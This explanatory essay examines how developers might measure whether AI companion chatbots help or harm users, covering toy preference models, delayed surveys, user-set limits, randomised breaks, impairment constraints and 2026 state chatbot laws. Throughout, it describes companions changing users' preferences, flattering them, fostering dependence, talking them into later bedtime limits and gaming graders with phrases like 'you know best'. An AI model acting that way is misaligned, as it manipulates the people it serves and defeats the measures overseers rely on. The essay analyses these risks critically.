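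Relying on the original Bob's scores avoids the problem here but creates others. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist to begin with, those scores would favour keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would later have come to question them.

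The same scores can also fit influence that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired but wants them once she is energised. If she has the scores above, her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs a view about which changes in a person are legitimate, and that view cannot be derived from their scores alone.

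Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and all of them either allowed objectionable influence in some example or were too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the outcome at least as good as if it had done nothing. That would rule out any action in Bob's and Diana's cases, but user (b) might fare better. Both the user who makes plans in the morning and the one who wants to stay up at night would prefer an hour's conversation followed by bed to no conversation, so a companion that said goodnight after an hour could pass the test.

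Simply optimising for longer periods doesn't help either. Changing Bob causes an initial loss that the system can't recover in two steps but recovers many times over in a year. Very short periods cause a different problem. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust tomorrow, and a system that optimises only for today will choose it.

These toy examples use invented scores. They show what an objective rewards, but a real system may never discover a strategy that takes months to work, particularly if it learns from one reply at a time. Still, Carroll and colleagues point out that sycophancy is an expected result of training on people's opinions of a reply after they have read it, because flattery can improve those opinions. The model is a reason to be wary of any measure that a companion could improve by changing the user's mind.

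### Asking later, and asking about the rest of life

A company could contact a random sample of users after several months, including people who had left, and ask whether they were glad of the time they had spent. This could reveal user (d)'s regret, which session ratings miss. But waiting may not change the company's choice of model. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging. That lead fell to 4 points by the twentieth session, so a developer who waited until then would still have preferred a warmer model. At that rate the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but the decline might not have continued.

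Delayed reports are easy to manipulate. The company chooses when to survey people, and it can improve the result by surveying only current users, who are the least likely to have regrets. The reports also arrive too late for companies that release new models every few months. Developers would probably train a model to predict the delayed answers from early behaviour, so much of the target would again be a guess about what people would say.

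Companies can ask users sooner how well the companion fits with their work, sleep and friendships. In the study of Nintendo players by Ballou and colleagues, such judgements were associated with well-being but hours of play were not, though nobody knows which causes which. The question would probably separate user (a) from user (b), but user (c) might say that everything fits perfectly. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations". A person who has stopped expecting a career may be in a similar position. A companion could also improve its score by agreeing that the user's boss is unreasonable and their friends are boring, until the user no longer thinks the job or the friends are worth protecting.

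### Limits that users set in advance

Carroll and colleagues introduce their paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow, as does an AI companion that has agreed to a bedtime with its user when the user later asks to keep talking.

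A company could measure how often users stop for the evening by the time they chose, or how many minutes they run over. This is easy because the company already logs the times, and it requires no medical information. Many people would probably use such limits, as most participants did in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

But if the company trains the companion to keep users' evenings within the limits they set, the companion can succeed by persuading them to set later limits. This would work especially well at eleven at night, when user (b) wants to stay. The company can prevent much of this by keeping the subject out of the conversation. Users could choose their limits on a plain settings screen during the day, and any change could take effect the next day. Even well-designed limits don't help user (c), who doesn't want one, or user (d), who saw no need for one at the time.

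### Taking the product away

A company could test how people fare without its AI companion by recruiting volunteers, suspending the service for a random half of them, and comparing the two groups' sleep, mood, work and contact with friends. Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial of giving up AI shows that this is feasible, although the fall in loneliness it found was small and statistically fragile. Unlike session ratings, this method measures what conversations with the companion displace, and a companion can't do well on it just by getting people to rate more generously.

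A product judged by how much worse people's evenings are without it can do well by making them dependent, however. In the earlier invented example of rational addiction, an evening with the companion was worth 9 in the first month and an evening without it was worth 6. After a year, the values had fallen to 7 and 3. A one-night break would show the companion adding 3 points in the first month and 4 after a year. The product would appear to have improved, although the user now enjoys every evening less. An evening with the companion is now worth only 1 point more than the 6 that an evening without it was worth before the habit formed.

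A company that used short breaks to choose between versions could therefore favour the one that people find hardest to be without. Longer breaks would help if people recover. Randomising who starts using the product would be better still, though this takes longer and the company would learn little about people who are already attached. Breaks are also hard on anyone who relies on the companion in a crisis, so a trial would need to offer them other support.

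### Damage as a constraint

No single number has to capture everything that is good for a user. A developer could continue to train for enjoyment but refuse to release any version that leaves too many people with functional impairment. Gabriel suggests something similar in treating harm to human interests as a rough boundary that AI should not cross. If *E* is average enjoyment, *D* is the share of users whom the product impairs, and *d* is the largest share that the company will accept, the aim is to

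$$\text{maximise } E \quad \text{subject to} \quad D \le d$$

Suppose a new version makes 98% of users better off by 0.03 standard deviations, and leaves the other 2% impaired and one standard deviation worse off. The average rises by 0.98 × 0.03 − 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. A company that maximised the average would release this version, but one that set *d* at 1% would not.

To measure *D*, the company could randomly assign users to versions and survey them about failed attempts to stop and damage to sleep and work. Clinicians could interview some of those who report problems, since questionnaires produce many false alarms when a problem is rare. Depression and other troubles that people would have had anyway should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups would suggest that the product caused it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would require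 about 14,000 respondents per version. Few universities could afford a survey that large, but a company with millions of users could, even with a low response rate.

A company could still cheat by choosing vague questions. Its figures might also improve by accident if people whose lives are going very badly stop answering surveys or leave the app. The analysis should therefore include everyone assigned to a version at the start, and researchers should try to reach those who left.

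Privacy is a serious objection to asking users whether they can stop using a product. Their answers are health information, and the company could use them to identify its most dependable customers, the people who can't stop. An outside body could run the survey and give the company only the totals.

The objection from paternalism is weaker than it looks when a company uses the questionnaire results to choose between versions, because users (a) and (c) can still talk for as long as they like. It becomes much stronger if the company uses the same questionnaire to lock out individuals, because many of them would be flagged by mistake and user (c) never asked for help.

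### Written standards

Experts or company staff can also write a standard for how a companion should behave, and people or other AI models can grade its replies against that standard. The standard might require the companion to accept a goodbye the first time. This is the most direct way to apply the ideal that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. Since the user's opinion isn't the target, the companion has less to gain from changing it.

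The evidence for written standards is mixed. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had been trained towards such standards but did little to prevent disempowering replies. Their grader sometimes relied on phrases like "you know best", so a companion could game a standard by adding the phrase and changing nothing else. A grader also can't tell from a transcript whether the user got to work the next morning.

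Applied to people who live as the four users do, the measures would probably give these results:

| Measure | User (a) | User (b) | User (c) | User (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed report | Glad of the time | Probably not glad | Glad of the time | Regret |
| Fit with the rest of life | Good | Poor | Good, if (c) has adapted to the damage | Good at the time |
| Limits set in advance | None needed | Set and broken | None set | None set |
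| Randomised break | Little change in sleep or work | Better sleep and work | Better sleep and work, but misses the companion | Depends on what the evenings displaced |
| Impairment check | No problem | Problem | Problem | No problem |

The table leaves out written standards because they assess the companion's behaviour, which could be identical in all four cases. Only the breaks and the impairment check are likely to show what is happening to user (c), and only the delayed report shows user (d)'s regret. A company that cared about all four users would have to combine several measures and decide what to do when the results conflict.

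### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI has rejected time spent as a goal and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is better than relying on thumbs-up ratings, provided that the product isn't also changing what satisfies people. But OpenAI also measures how regularly people return, and user (b) would score very well on that.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a rule that they should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. Similarly, under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

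Under the comparison with a friend, user (b)'s nightly returns don't count as success. Reflective endorsement is harder to test for user (c), because the AI may have influenced that user's reflections. Neither document states how much weight user ratings carry in training, so readers can learn what the companies want their models to do but not how strongly the training rewards something else.

### What the law requires

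Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

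Ten of the laws give extra protection to minors. They generally require reasonable measures against features that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards, and against emotional dependence, for example when a chatbot discourages a child from seeking help from adults. Gluck's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) singles out Oregon and Washington for extending regulation to how chatbots optimise engagement. Both states' laws will let individuals sue providers for damages (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

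According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the state's 2025 law would have required reasonable steps to stop AI companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists three protections for minors in the law as passed, and this requirement isn't among them. One of the three is a reminder every three hours to take a break, which a teenager who talked for three hours a night would get only at the end of the conversation.

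In September 2026, California replaced those protections with a stricter statute, Adam's Law. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot to children, a company must assess risks such as severe psychological harm and describe how it has reduced them. It must also undergo independent audits. The chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications must be off by default for children, and only a parent can change the default settings, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. The risk assessment comes closest to the impairment check described above, but Eichen and Leong's list of harms doesn't mention compulsive use, so a company would have to consider compulsive use only if it counted as one of the listed harms.

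New York added a stricter law for minors in October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans twelve categories of unsafe features. Bill text published by the New York State Senate included proposed bans on flattery and sycophancy, emotional appeals, and the use of personal matters disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. A ban on flattery would directly limit what a company can gain by training on approval. The twelve-hour rule would probably make a companion easier to leave, but it would also prevent the companion from reminding users of goals they had mentioned earlier, such as being asleep by eleven.

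Protecting minors has drawbacks. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) opposed an earlier version of the New York bill, arguing that its broad definitions would cut young people off from educational and research tools. Age checks also require companies to collect sensitive information about everyone. To limit this, New York's law requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification and to delete the age data after the check.

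Adults get much less protection from these laws. If the four users are over 18, companies must generally tell them that they are talking to an AI and respond if they mention suicide, but the rules on engagement and dependence are mostly for children. Adam's Law could change this indirectly, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone. The company might then switch off the companion's memory for some adults, whether or not they have a problem. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026.

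Little is known about whether companies comply. New York's 2025 law allows fines of up to $15,000 a day but doesn't require companies to report anything, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's annual reports don't begin until July 2027, and most of the other states' laws are not yet in force. Even if every company followed the disclosure rules, we would learn little about compulsive use, because user (b) already knows that the companion is an AI. Audits under Adam's Law could be more informative if auditors examine what happens to young users as well as whether the required settings are in place.
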